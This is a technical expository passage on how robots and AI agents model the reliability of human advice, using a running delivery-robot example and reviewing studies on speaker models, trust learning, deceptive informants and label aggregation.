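P(E | T) is the likelihood of the agent's experience E under theory T. The program splits a game into small events, such as an object moving or disappearing. For each event, it restores the game to the state just before the event and simulates the agent's action 20 times under T. If the yellow square killed the player in the real game and does so in 15 of the 20 simulations, that event has a likelihood of 0.75. The program multiplies the likelihoods of all the events, which assumes that they are independent given the theory.

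The speaker model, P(L | T), is the probability that a language model would write exactly the message L when given a description of theory T and instructions to write advice for a future player. The language model is Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. For example, "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more probable if T contains the rule that yellow kills the player.

Because the calculation covers the whole message, omissions also count as evidence. Advice that never mentions yellow is less probable under a theory in which yellow kills, since a speaker who knew that would usually mention it. This is an advantage over a model of single phrases, but it depends on speakers being thorough. Colas and colleagues found that in one game, *plaqueAttack*, people often left out important rules they had discovered.

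Even a game with five kinds of object allows more than 10²⁰ theories, so the agent keeps only 20 at a time. It updates them with a particle filter, which also tries changing one rule in each theory and decides whether to keep the change based on how it affects the theory's probability. The language model speeds this up by answering multiple-choice questions about the message, such as what happens to the player when it touches a yellow object. The agent draws half of its proposed rules from those answers and half from its ordinary method. It plans its actions with the most probable theory, but also gives some value to trying things the 20 theories disagree about.

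#### What the advice changed

Colas and colleagues tested the agent and human players on ten games. They recruited 122 people online and analysed data from 120, each of whom played five games. A third of the people received no advice, a third read a message from an earlier human player, and a third read one that the agent had written. The agent played 20 times in each condition.

Human advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. In four games, players who had read a warning died 37% to 67% less often than those who had not. When the same language model played without theories or simulations, advice did not significantly improve its learning. This suggests that much of the benefit came from combining the advice with an explicit model of the game.

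In a separate experiment, ten agents played in sequence, with two lives each, and each wrote advice for the next. Results improved along the chain in every game that the first agent had not already mastered, with occasional setbacks in two of them. One of those two, *plaqueAttack*, has two workable strategies, and a message describing only one could steer later agents away from the other.

The agent learned more from messages by other agents than from messages by people, even when those agents based their advice on games that people had played. The difference therefore came from the way the messages were written. Some people wrote messages like "orange is like terminator", which other people can use but the speaker model handles badly.

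#### The false warning

Eleven percent of the human messages contained errors. One wrongly warned that the green blocks in the game *avoidGeorge* were dangerous. The person and the agent who received this warning touched no green blocks in the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average.

An agent that never touches green gets no experience that could correct the message, like the delivery robot that a warning keeps out of a corridor. The agent should try to test green if its theories disagree about it. But it measures disagreement as 1 minus the share of theories that back the most popular outcome, which is zero when all 20 agree. Twenty theories can't reliably represent small doubts, because a possibility with a probability of 2% would be missing from 20 independent draws about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

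The human player had at least read in the instructions that messages might contain mistakes, but the agent's formula has no term for mistakes. P(L | T) is the probability that a speaker who believes T would write the message, but the agent uses it as the probability of the message if T is true. This is equivalent to setting P(belief | world) to 1 for the correct belief in the formula at the start of this section.

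The delivery robot can show how much this matters. Suppose the receptionist expresses herself very clearly: if she believes the corridor is blocked she says so 99% of the time, and if she believes it is open she says "blocked" only 1% of the time. A robot that considers only her wording has a likelihood ratio of 99, and her report raises the probability of a blockage from 0.2 to 0.96. But if her belief is right only 80% of the time, the ratio is

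(0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) = 3.9

and the probability rises only to 0.49. However clearly she speaks, the ratio cannot exceed 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Clear wording shows what she believes, and it can't make up for her being wrong one time in five.

Colas and colleagues argue that the speaker model need not match human speech exactly, because only the relative likelihoods of theories matter. This holds for deciding which theory comes out ahead, but the size of the likelihood ratio also determines how much experience it takes to overturn a message. Here the ratio comes from a language model's estimate of how people phrase advice, which doesn't account for how often they are wrong. The researchers say that such agents will need a way to judge the reliability of advice, and they suggest choosing between teachers or combining several. If the robot learns how often a person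 has been right, a builder could also use that record to add a reliability term.

The method is also slow for now, as a run took between an hour and a day with one high-end graphics processor. The agent received exact positions and colours instead of camera images.

### Text as an input to prediction

The agents in this group have no separate likelihood for language. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2023) extends DreamerV3 into Dynalang, an agent that takes in one image and one fragment of text at every step. Dynalang is trained to predict an encoding of its next observation. If it reads that the book is in the bedroom and later finds the book there, it learns to connect the sentence with that sight, even when the book is irrelevant to its task.

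Lin and colleagues argue that learning to predict the state of the world from a sentence is easier than learning directly how to act on the sentence. When a household robot hears "I put the bowls away", it should move on to the next job if it is cleaning up, or fetch the bowls if it is serving dinner. In both cases, it should predict that the bowls are in the cabinet.

Such an agent can learn to discount unreliable text if its training includes some. But it learns the result of Bayes' rule for its training environment without separating the speaker's accuracy from the prior. A predictor trained in the delivery robot's building, where 20% of mornings have a blockage, would learn that the receptionist's "blocked" is right half the time. In another building, where 5% of mornings have a blockage, the same report from an equally accurate person should give a probability of only 0.17. If the predictor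 still used its old figure, its estimate would be nearly three times too high. A robot that stores the speaker's accuracy and the blockage rate separately would need to change only the blockage rate.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Guided World Models*, emphasised that putting text into the world model also lets a single statement, such as "the floor is slippery", change a robot's predictions for every task at once. They tested this in Messenger, a game on a 10 × 10 grid in which the player must collect a message from one character and take it to another while avoiding an enemy. A short manual describes each character's name, movement and role.

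The hard part for the model was attaching each description to the right character. A standard Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicted the game barely better than a model that received no text. Zhang and colleagues did much better with a network designed to match each description to one character. In the hardest setting, a person gave an agent with this model feedback on its plans by describing the game. The agent earned three to four times the average reward of an agent whose model could not use text.

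*Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) introduces LED-WM, which matches each character to a sentence by the character's name and by whether it is approaching the player, moving away or standing still. On new Messenger games, LED-WM won every game in the easiest stage and 35% in the hardest. Dynalang, which has no explicit matching step, won at most a few per cent of the new games when Nguyen and Lee retrained and tested it.

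LED-WM did less well when it had trained on only one combination of movements and was tested on others. It won 52% of those test games, compared with 76% for an older method, CRL. Nguyen and Lee suspect that their model had learned false links between names and roles, such as "a dog is always a goal", which CRL is built to prevent. An agent that has learned this link may ignore an accurate manual because the dog was a goal in every game it has played.

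More recent work has mostly moved to other kinds of text. The 2026 survey *World Models* contrasts LED-WM with systems such as LIMT, whose world model receives a description of the task instead of the environment. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes agents whose observations are text. One of them, Imagine-then-Plan, tries out actions in a learned model and adjusts how many steps it looks ahead. In such environments a program normally writes the text, and the text is accurate, as is the manual in Messenger. These results therefore show that agents can learn to use correct text, but they don't show how agents would handle a colleague's mistaken message in the same stream.

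### When a phrase is matched to the wrong object

Suppose the receptionist says "the corridor by the kitchen is blocked". The building has two kitchens, one of them beside the short corridor. She means the corridor by the other kitchen, which is indeed blocked, but the robot matches her words to the short corridor.

With a human-sensor model, the robot uses the correct likelihood but updates its belief about the wrong corridor. It raises the probability that the short corridor is blocked from 0.2 to 0.5 and takes the long way. If it later finds the short corridor open, it counts her true report as an error and wrongly lowers its estimate of her accuracy. The language model in the bag search extracted the right target, relation and landmark from 97.7% of sentences, but the buildings were numbered, so there was little doubt about which landmark a person meant.

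When a speaker model goes wrong, a true message can raise the probability of a false theory and lead the program to propose similar false theories, so the correct one may drop out of the 20. Colours made it fairly easy to match words to objects in the games of Colas and colleagues, but colour names still varied. In three games, sample messages from people describe squares as yellow where the agent's messages call them gold. In a game with both colours, a warning about one could be applied to the other. Speakers also mix up objects. One message told players to push blue into orange, when blue had to touch yellow.

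When a predictor matches a description to the wrong character, the error is hidden in the network's internal values. If a Messenger agent swaps the descriptions of the enemy and the character carrying the message, it walks into the enemy and loses a point, when it could have earned 1.5 by finishing the game. Its behavior looks the same as that of an agent that read a false manual.

A robot can reduce the effect of a wrong match by considering more than one possible match, as the wheelchair does with its candidate maps. The likelihood is then an average over the possible meanings, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose both corridors have a 0.2 prior probability of a blockage and the receptionist is 80% accurate about each. If the robot is 70% sure that she means the short corridor, her report raises the probability of a blockage there to 0.41, compared with 0.5 if it were certain, and the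 long route is still slightly better. If the two meanings are equally probable, the probability rises only to 0.35, and the robot should go the short way.

The log described earlier should therefore record the receptionist's exact words, any gesture, and the probability of each possible match. If the robot finds the short corridor open, it can then consider whether it picked the wrong kitchen before concluding that she was wrong. Asking her which kitchen she meant may resolve the question.

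## Learning whom to rely on from outcomes

All the calculations so far used an accuracy of 80% for the receptionist without explaining where the robot got that figure. The robot can estimate it from her record, by marking her report as true or false each time it sees the corridor for itself after hearing from her. Other methods can estimate accuracy when nobody can check the reports, but they require other assumptions.

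### Counting true and false reports

The simplest method treats her accuracy as an unknown number x. A true report has probability x and a false one 1 − x, so a record of t true and f false reports has a likelihood of xᵗ(1 − x)ᶠ. If the robot's prior for x is a *Beta distribution*, a curve of the same form, then Bayes' rule produces another Beta distribution, and only a pair of counts changes. The estimated accuracy is

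T / (T + F)

where T and F count the true and false reports, each including a starting amount. The starting amounts express the prior, as if the robot had already seen that many reports.

Starting counts of 8 true reports and 2 false ones give an estimate of 80%, as do counts of 80 and 20. One more false report lowers the first estimate to 8/11, or 73%, but lowers the second only to 79%. The robot therefore has to store the counts as well as the percentage, as it does for the corridor's blockage rate.

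The Beta count allows for any accuracy between 0 and 1, but a builder may have reason to think that people fall into a few types. Suppose the receptionist is either reliable and right 90% of the time, or guessing and right 50% of the time. The robot gives "reliable" a prior probability of 0.75, so her expected accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.80 as before. She says the short corridor is blocked. A minute later the robot passes it on another errand and finds it open.

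| | Reliable | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the outcome | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of a false report | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| After division by the sum, 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The probability that she is reliable falls by half, to 0.375, and her expected accuracy falls to 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.5, or 0.65. That is below the 0.71 at which a "blocked" report justifies the long corridor. If she says "blocked" again the next morning, the probability of a blockage rises only to 0.32, so the robot should go the short way. With the Beta counts of 8 and 2, it would rise to 0.40, which is enough to justify the long corridor.

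The two methods disagree here because assuming two types gives a single mistake more weight. A Beta count would also give 0.65 if its starting record were worth 4.3 reports instead of 10. The methods differ more after a long run of errors, because the Beta estimate can fall towards zero but the two-type estimate can never fall below 0.5.

In the two-type model, an informant regains trust slowly after a false report. A false report divides the odds that she is reliable by 5 (0.5 / 0.1), while a true one multiplies them by only 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5), so she needs three true reports to make up for a single false one.

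### Outcomes the robot misses or misreads

If the robot had passed the corridor after an hour instead of a minute, somebody might have removed the ladder in the meantime. With the earlier figures (a blockage clears within the hour with probability 0.3, and a new one appears with probability 0.05), finding the corridor open then would lower the probability that she is reliable only to 0.49. A robot that doesn't allow for such changes will underrate people who accurately report things that change quickly.

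A bigger problem is that the robot's choices determine which reports it can check. It takes the short corridor when she says "open" and avoids it when she says "blocked", so it mostly sees outcomes for "open" reports. Because the corridor is usually open, those reports are right 94% of the time even if she is only 80% accurate both when it is open and when it is blocked. A robot that counted these outcomes would put her accuracy at 94%. When she said "blocked", it would then raise the probability of a blockage to 0.80 instead of 0.50. The builder can avoid this by having the robot occasionally look at the corridor after a "blocked" report, which takes time, or by including how often she says "blocked" in the calculation.

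### Helpers who may not answer

In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) describe a robot that has to choose a route partly by who is along it. The robot can lose track of where it is and ask people in nearby offices, who can tell it where it is but not where it should go. In the model, each person has an availability α, an accuracy η and a penalty λ for being interrupted. The penalty applies only if the person answers, on the assumption that someone who ignored the question was not bothered by it.

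The probability of a correct answer is the person's availability times their accuracy, α × η. Someone with an availability of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.5 answers correctly 35% of the time, answers wrongly 35% of the time and stays silent for the remaining 30%. These probabilities go into the observation model of a POMDP, and a standard planner then decides where to drive and whom to ask.

The robot knows the costs from the start but has to learn the other two numbers while it works. The learning algorithm, LM-HOP, repeats four steps:

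1. The robot usually either follows its current plan or tries a random action, depending on a random draw.
2. If it asks a question and gets an answer, it raises its availability estimates. If it gets no answer, it lowers them.
3. If it gets an answer, it also adjusts its accuracy estimates, according to whether the answer agrees with where it thinks it is.
4. If a statistical test shows with 95% confidence that an estimate differs from the one behind the current plan, it computes a new plan.

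Rosenthal and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with two people. In one run of 5,000 trips, both people were always correct when they answered. The robot started out assuming that neither would ever answer, and ended up estimating that they were available 67% and 41% of the time. The true values were 70% and 40%. In other runs, it learned each person's availability and accuracy together.

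Estimates came close to the true values within 1,000 to 2,000 simulated trips. A real delivery robot that asks for help ten times a day would need three to seven months to get that far, and the receptionist might have changed jobs by then. The robot computed a new plan only 20 to 40 times, compared with a thousand to a million for earlier learning methods on problems of a similar size.

LM-HOP also earned less reward in the benchmark than a robot that only follows its current best plan, averaging 3.02 per trip against 4.74, although the paper's introduction claims that it earns more. The researchers prefer LM-HOP because the other robot's results depended heavily on which path it happened to choose first. A robot that knew the true values from the start would have averaged 5.58. By the probabilities in the benchmark, one that never asked anyone should average about 5, so there was little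 to gain from asking people.

#### Blaming the wrong person

The robot asks because it is unsure where it is, so it is also unsure whom it is asking. LM-HOP therefore divides the credit or blame among all the people the robot might have asked, in proportion to the probability that the robot was at each person's office.

Suppose the robot gives office 2 a probability of 0.7 and office 3 a probability of 0.3. It has asked ten questions so far, its availability estimate for both people is 0.5, and nobody answers the latest question. The estimate drops to 0.465 for office 2 and 0.485 for office 3, even though the robot put this question to only one of them. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this may keep the estimates from ever reaching the true values. If one person always answers and another never does, some unanswered questions will still lower the estimate for the one who always answers.

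Estimates of accuracy have the same problem. If the person in office 3 correctly tells the robot where it is, but the robot still assigns a higher probability to office 2 when it grades the answer, the algorithm records this mostly as a mistake by the person in office 2. The delivery robot would make a similar error if it confused two colleagues' faces or voices. If it logged the probability of each possible speaker, it could redo the grading later.

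#### Asking the same person twice

A second reading from a noisy sensor can correct the first. But Rosenthal and colleagues assume that a person who is asked the same question twice will give the same answer, so their robot does something else instead of asking again.

The receptionist's first report raises the delivery robot's estimated probability of a blockage from 0.2 to 0.5. If the robot treated a repetition as independent evidence, the probability would rise to 0.8. But she would repeat herself whether her belief was true or false, so the probability should stay at 0.5. For the same reason, if she turns out to be wrong, the robot should count one error against her, however many times she repeated the report. Asking again does help if the robot may have misheard her, since mishearings can differ from one exchange to the next.

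### Learning reliability as part of the task

*Integrating Visual Learning and Hierarchical Planning for Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sridharan, 2013) describes a different early solution, in which a robot compares how much human feedback and sensor feedback each improve its performance and relies more on the one that helps more. The robot doesn't need to grade individual statements, but it also doesn't get an estimate of either source's accuracy that Bayes' rule could use.

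Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, extend the two-type calculation to five types and make the person's type part of the hidden state that the agent tracks. Their agent receives suggestions about what to do, which are instructions and not reports, but the update works in the same way. A suggester's type is a number λ. It determines how likely the suggester is to recommend each action σ in state s:

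P(σ | s, λ) ∝ exp(λ Q(s, σ))

Q(s, σ) is how well the agent can expect to do after taking action σ in state s. With λ = 0, all suggestions are equally probable. If three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with λ = 1 recommends the best one 67% of the time, and one with λ = 5 almost always does. The agent considers λ values of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. After each suggestion or sensor reading, it updates its beliefs about the environment and the suggester together, so it can learn that advice was bad without ever seeing the full state.

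One test was RockSample, a standard problem in which a simulated rover decides which rocks are worth sampling. The table gives average rewards.

| Agent | Poor suggester (λ = 1) | Good suggester (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Receives no suggestions | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Uses suggestions without modelling reliability | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Always assumes λ = 1 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Always assumes λ = 5 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
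| Learns λ | 23.6 | 27.8 |

An agent that learned the right value did almost as well as one that was given it in advance. Agents lost 8.6 points by overrating a poor suggester but only 1.0 by underrating a good one. If that holds elsewhere, a builder who has to guess how reliable a suggester is should guess low. Even the poor suggester was useful to an agent that discounted the advice correctly.

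The simulated suggesters followed the formula exactly, and their types were among the five that the agent considered. Real people may not fit any of these types. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent can also decide when to ask for a suggestion, with a penalty for asking and a fixed limit on the number of requests.

Language models can show a different weakness, changing their reliance in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios, each with an unreliable partner and three decisions. Each scenario specified how the partner behaved and the penalty for each action, so a program could calculate the best choice exactly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all three decisions in 314 scenarios (97%), while the other models did so in 57% to 82%.

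In 36 further tests, Chu and Huang showed each model two versions of a partner's history. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice between versions in all 36 pairs, but it chose the best action in both versions in only 86% of pairs. In one example, an ordinary contract was best after the partner had succeeded, and a contract with performance incentives was best after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the incentive contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Giving models the correct probabilities removed some errors but introduced others. So a builder can't assume that a language model with an accurate record of the receptionist will choose the right corridor. Calculating the expected times in ordinary code is safer. The scenarios also told the models how partners behave, which a robot in a new building would have to learn.

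### Ignorance and deceit

A record of errors doesn't show why a person was wrong. The robot should ignore someone who is guessing, because their statements provide no information, but it can learn from someone who knows the truth and hides it, because whatever they say is probably false.

Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, tested 119 preschoolers in three experiments. Children heard two speakers give conflicting names for an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds preferred a speaker who had named familiar objects correctly to one who had named them incorrectly, but three-year-olds did not. Both age groups preferred a knowledgeable speaker to one who had admitted not knowing the names.

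One explanation is that three-year-olds understand that a person can lack knowledge before they understand that a person can hold a false belief. Another is that they have trouble keeping track of who said what. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, made the speakers easier to tell apart, for instance by referring to each by her shirt colour, and had them name four familiar objects each. Three-year-olds now preferred a speaker who was always right to one who was always wrong. But when one speaker was right three times out of four and the other never, they chose at random. Four-year-olds chose the more accurate speaker in every condition, including when one was right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds distrust anyone who makes a single mistake, while four-year-olds compare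 how often people are wrong, much as the Beta count does. A robot that used the three-year-olds' rule would soon distrust all its informants, because everyone makes mistakes.

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, turned the distinction between knowledge and intent into a formula. It adds both to the earlier link between the speaker's words, belief and world:

P(words | world, knowledge, intent) = Σ P(words | belief, intent) × P(belief | world, knowledge)

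In this model, a knowledgeable speaker believes the truth, and an ignorant one believes something at random. A helpful speaker chooses words that lead the listener to the speaker's own belief, and an unhelpful one chooses words that lead away from it. The listener uses those words to infer the state of the world, the speaker's knowledge and the speaker's intent. Beta distributions describe how often each speaker tends to be knowledgeable and helpful.

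The model had to track both knowledge and intent to fit four sets of experiments. In one of them, by Mascaro and Sperber, a puppet looked under two cups, so the child knew that the puppet had seen where a sweet was. The experimenter warned that the puppet always told lies, and the puppet then pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77% of the time. A model that tracked only knowledge would have chosen the cup the puppet pointed to, as three-year-olds did. Shafto and colleagues reproduced the three-year-olds' choice by giving the model a stronger prior that people are helpful, 0.9 compared with 0.6 for four-year-olds. They note that three-year-olds may not know what a liar is. In a later analysis over a wider range of ages, Eaves and a colleague also found that children's reasoning about intent develops clearly while their reasoning about knowledge hardly changes.

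The delivery robot can allow for deceit by adding a third type to its calculation. Suppose a deceiver is right only 10% of the time, and the priors are 0.75 for reliable, 0.20 for guessing and 0.05 for deceiving.

| False reports in a row | Reliable | Guessing | Deceiving | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
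| 3 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Guessing is still the better explanation after one false report, but deceit is the better explanation after three, and another report of "blocked" then lowers the probability of a blockage from 0.2 to 0.08. With only the two original types, the probability would stay at about 0.2.

Believing the opposite of what someone says is risky. It works best when there are only two possibilities, since if the sweet is not under one cup, it must be under the other. With twenty corridors, a lie about which one is open rules out only one of them. A deceiver who notices the reversal can also start telling the truth. And the receptionist may have been describing the corridor by the other kitchen all along, which the three-type model doesn't consider unless the builder adds that possibility.

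### A robot that learned to expect tricks

Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Would a robot trust you?*, put a related model into Pepper, a humanoid robot, and gave it a task that psychologists had used with 90 children aged three to five. A person hides a sticker in one of two places and then points to one. Helpers always point to the place with the sticker, and trickers always point to the other place. In the study with children, only the five-year-olds told helpers and trickers apart.

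The robot recognises people by their faces and keeps a separate *Bayesian network* for each person. This is a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which others, together with the probabilities for each influence. The network has four variables, each with the value "left" or "right": what the person believes, where the person points, what the robot believes and where the robot searches. The person's belief influences where they point, and the robot's search depends on that pointing and on the robot's own belief.

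In a familiarisation phase, the robot followed each person's advice six times, looked for the sticker and recorded the result. It then estimated the network's probabilities from these counts. When the person pointed again, the robot used the network to calculate where to search. The probability that it should search the place indicated was 0.65 for a helper and 0.35 for a tricker, so with the tricker it looked in the other place and found the sticker.

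Vinanzi and colleagues also ran a version of the robot with an "immature" understanding of other minds, and it followed the tricker just as the younger children did. The robot did not develop from one version into the other, because the programmers built in the difference. When a person gave a wrong tip, the mature version recorded that the person had believed the opposite of what they indicated, while the immature version recorded that the person had believed the tip.

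The mature version therefore treats every wrong tip as a trick. The researchers say that estimating a person's belief lets the robot tell trickery from an honest mistake, but the experiment included no honest mistakes, because participants had instructions to be always right or always wrong. If the receptionist misread a sign, the robot would record that she had known better. To tell a mistake from a trick, it would need evidence about what she could have known, such as whether she had been near the corridor that morning. The children had this kind of evidence when they saw the puppet look under the cups.

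### How to keep the records

#### One accuracy per person or several

A receptionist may know much more about meeting rooms than about corridors. Suppose she has been right about rooms in 18 cases out of 20 and about corridors in 2 out of 5. Her combined accuracy is 80%, and if the robot used that figure, it would go the long way when she reports a blockage. Her accuracy on corridors alone is 40%, but this is based on only five cases. A reasonable compromise is to start the corridor estimate at her 90% accuracy on rooms, but give that starting value the weight of only four reports. The estimate is then (3.6 + 2) / (4 + 5), or 62%, and the robot should go the short way.

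Children also consider the subject when deciding whom to rely on. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020) cites a study in which preschoolers turned to a strong person for tasks that needed strength and to a knowledgeable person for tasks that needed knowledge. Chu and Huang included similar scenarios, such as one in which a partner's results in one area are no evidence about another. Splitting the records too finely leaves too few outcomes in each, so a builder should separate subjects only where there is reason to expect accuracy to differ. At a minimum, the robot needs separate counts for "open" and "blocked" corridors to detect the colleague who says "open" every morning.

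A learner can also separate confident reports from hesitant ones. According to *Developmental Shifts in the Use of Accuracy and Calibration* (2026), adults judge informants by how often they are right and whether their confidence matches what they know, while four-year-olds use only accuracy. A receptionist who says "I'm not sure" before most of her mistakes is more useful than her overall accuracy suggests.

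#### Forgetting old evidence

People's accuracy changes. If the receptionist moves to a desk from which she can't see the corridor, her old record becomes misleading. With counts of 40 true and 10 false reports, she would have to make seven false reports in a row to fall below the 71% threshold. One remedy is to multiply both counts by 0.9 before adding each new outcome, so that older outcomes count for less and the total approaches 10. If her counts are then 8 true and 2 false, two false reports in a row are enough to bring her below the threshold.

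The disadvantage is that the estimate for a steady source fluctuates more. Asmar and Kochenderfer measured this in their own version, which assumes that the suggester may change type at each step with a small probability. With that probability set to 5% and a poor suggester who never changed, the ability to notice a change lowered the average reward in RockSample only slightly, from 23.6 to 23.3.

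As evidence fades in Asmar and Kochenderfer's version, the belief drifts towards giving all types the same probability. With the receptionist's two types, the probability that she is reliable would drift to 0.5, although the robot started at 0.75. If most people in the building are reliable, a holiday would lower the robot's trust in her without good reason. Letting the probability drift back to 0.75, the robot's starting level for strangers, avoids this.

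#### The starting level for strangers

Vinanzi and colleagues' robot forms its first impression of a stranger from its experience with other people. It draws five past episodes from memory, adds a mirror image of each to avoid favouring left or right, and builds the new person's network from these ten episodes. In simulations with eight earlier informants, robots that had met mostly helpers tended to trust a newcomer, and those that had met mostly trickers tended not to.

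Ten episodes were a compromise, because with fewer the robot would trust people too easily, and with many more it would be slow to revise its judgments. Memories fade with time, but the program keeps up to three copies of a surprising episode, such as a trick by someone who had always helped. The researchers wanted betrayals to be hard to forget, as they are for people. But if a robot needs to estimate how often strangers are right, the copies distort the estimate by counting rare events more than once.

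A learner can set a separate starting level for each group of speakers. *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* extends Shafto and colleagues' model so that a learner applies what it finds out about some speakers to others in the same group. The delivery robot could keep one starting level for staff and another for visitors. This speeds up learning where the groups differ, but a careful visitor would start at a lower level because other visitors had been careless.

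How much a stranger's statements tell the listener can also be weak evidence of whether to rely on them. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) found that children from the age of four preferred a speaker who said something informative, such as "a dibleur is a bird", to one who said only that a dibleur is a dibleur, although they had no evidence that the first speaker was right. They preferred the second speaker when the first speaker's statements were clearly wrong. A robot should give this cue little weight, since a liar can supply as much detail as anyone.

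The starting level matters most for robots like ACE, which asked strangers in the street and was unlikely to meet any of them again. A record for each passer-by would have been almost useless, but ACE could still have used the outcomes to estimate how often passers-by in general were right, and so how far to rely on the next one.

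## What can be learned when reports cannot be checked

The robot can build a record of someone's accuracy from outcomes only if it can see for itself whether their reports were true, and often it can't. If the receptionist says that the loading bay is locked at night, a robot that works only by day can't check her statement. According to learning theory, how much a robot can still learn from such reports depends heavily on how the errors arise. Random errors only slow learning, but copied or deliberate errors can limit the robot's accuracy however many reports it collects.

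### Random errors

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a learner that must find the correct rule among N candidates. For the delivery robot, one candidate might be "the loading bay is locked at night and on Sundays". Each example the learner receives pairs a situation (Sunday, 10 a.m.) with a report about it ("locked"). Each report is false with probability η, which is below one half, regardless of the situation and the other reports.

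The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest reports. To see why this works, take a rule that gives the wrong answer in a share d of situations. It disagrees with a report if the rule is wrong and the report is true, or if the rule is right and the report is false. The probability of a disagreement is therefore

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

If a share η of the reports are false, the correct rule disagrees with that share. A rule that is wrong in a share ε of situations disagrees with a larger share, η + ε(1 − 2η). For example, if 20% of reports are false, a rule that is wrong in a tenth of situations disagrees with 26% of them, compared with 20% for the correct rule. If 40% are false, the figures are 42% and 40%, so it takes many more reports to tell the two rules apart.

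Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many observations, so the number of reports grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². The full bound is

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Here m is a sufficient number of reports, and δ is the accepted probability of learning a rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of situations.

| Accuracy of the source | Error rate η | Reports needed, relative to no errors |
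|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 80% (the receptionist) | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 60% (the visitor) | 0.40 | 25 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 100 |

By this measure, the robot needs nine reports from the visitor for every one from the receptionist. The totals are very conservative. With 1,000 candidate rules, an ε of 10% and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 2,100 reports even if none are false, although a simpler argument shows that about 100 error-free reports are enough. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing sources than for planning how many reports to collect. At an error rate of one half, no number of reports is enough because, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains, each report is then as random as a coin toss and carries no information about the rule.

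The robot doesn't need to know the error rate η in advance. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the reports, and every other rule disagrees with at least that share, so the lowest disagreement rate in the list is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird give a procedure in which the robot first guesses that η is at most 1/4. If every rule's disagreement rate is too high to fit that guess, the robot collects a larger batch of reports and raises the guess to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on. The robot can estimate the receptionist's accuracy about the loading bay this way without seeing the bay at night.

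This only works if the correct rule is in the list. If the bay follows a delivery schedule that no candidate describes, the robot will count some of her true reports as errors. Searching the list can also take too long. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even when each rule is a set of conditions that must all hold, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

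### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Some questions don't follow any rule. If someone has left a ladder in the short corridor today, yesterday's reports can't show whether today's is true, but other people's reports might. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the observers:

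1. Start with the majority answer to each question.
2. Treat those answers as true for the moment, and count how often each source gives each answer when each truth holds.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every possible answer to each question.
4. Go back to step 2, but count each question in proportion to these probabilities. Repeat until the figures stop changing.

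In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), slightly simplified, step 3 is

P(truth is k | reports) ∝ π(k) × Πₘ P(report from source m | truth is k)

where π(k) is how common answer k is overall, and Π means that the program multiplies the terms for all sources.

Suppose "blocked" and "open" are equally common, and three sources are currently estimated to be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The first says "blocked" and the other two say "open". The first report gives odds of 9 to 1 for "blocked", and the other two together give odds of 4 × 2.33, or 9.3 to 1, for "open". The probability of a blockage is therefore 0.49. The next round of accuracy estimates credits the first source with 0.49 of a correct answer and the others with 0.51 each. A majority vote would have counted the first source as wrong and the other two as right.

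Dawid-Skene improves on majority voting when sources err independently. In a simulation from *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), with three annotators per item and no saboteurs, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7% of the correct labels and majority voting recovered 85.4%. When the annotators' errors depended on the true category, the gap widened to 88.1% against 79.4%, because Dawid-Skene estimates separate error rates for each category.

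### Why three sources are enough

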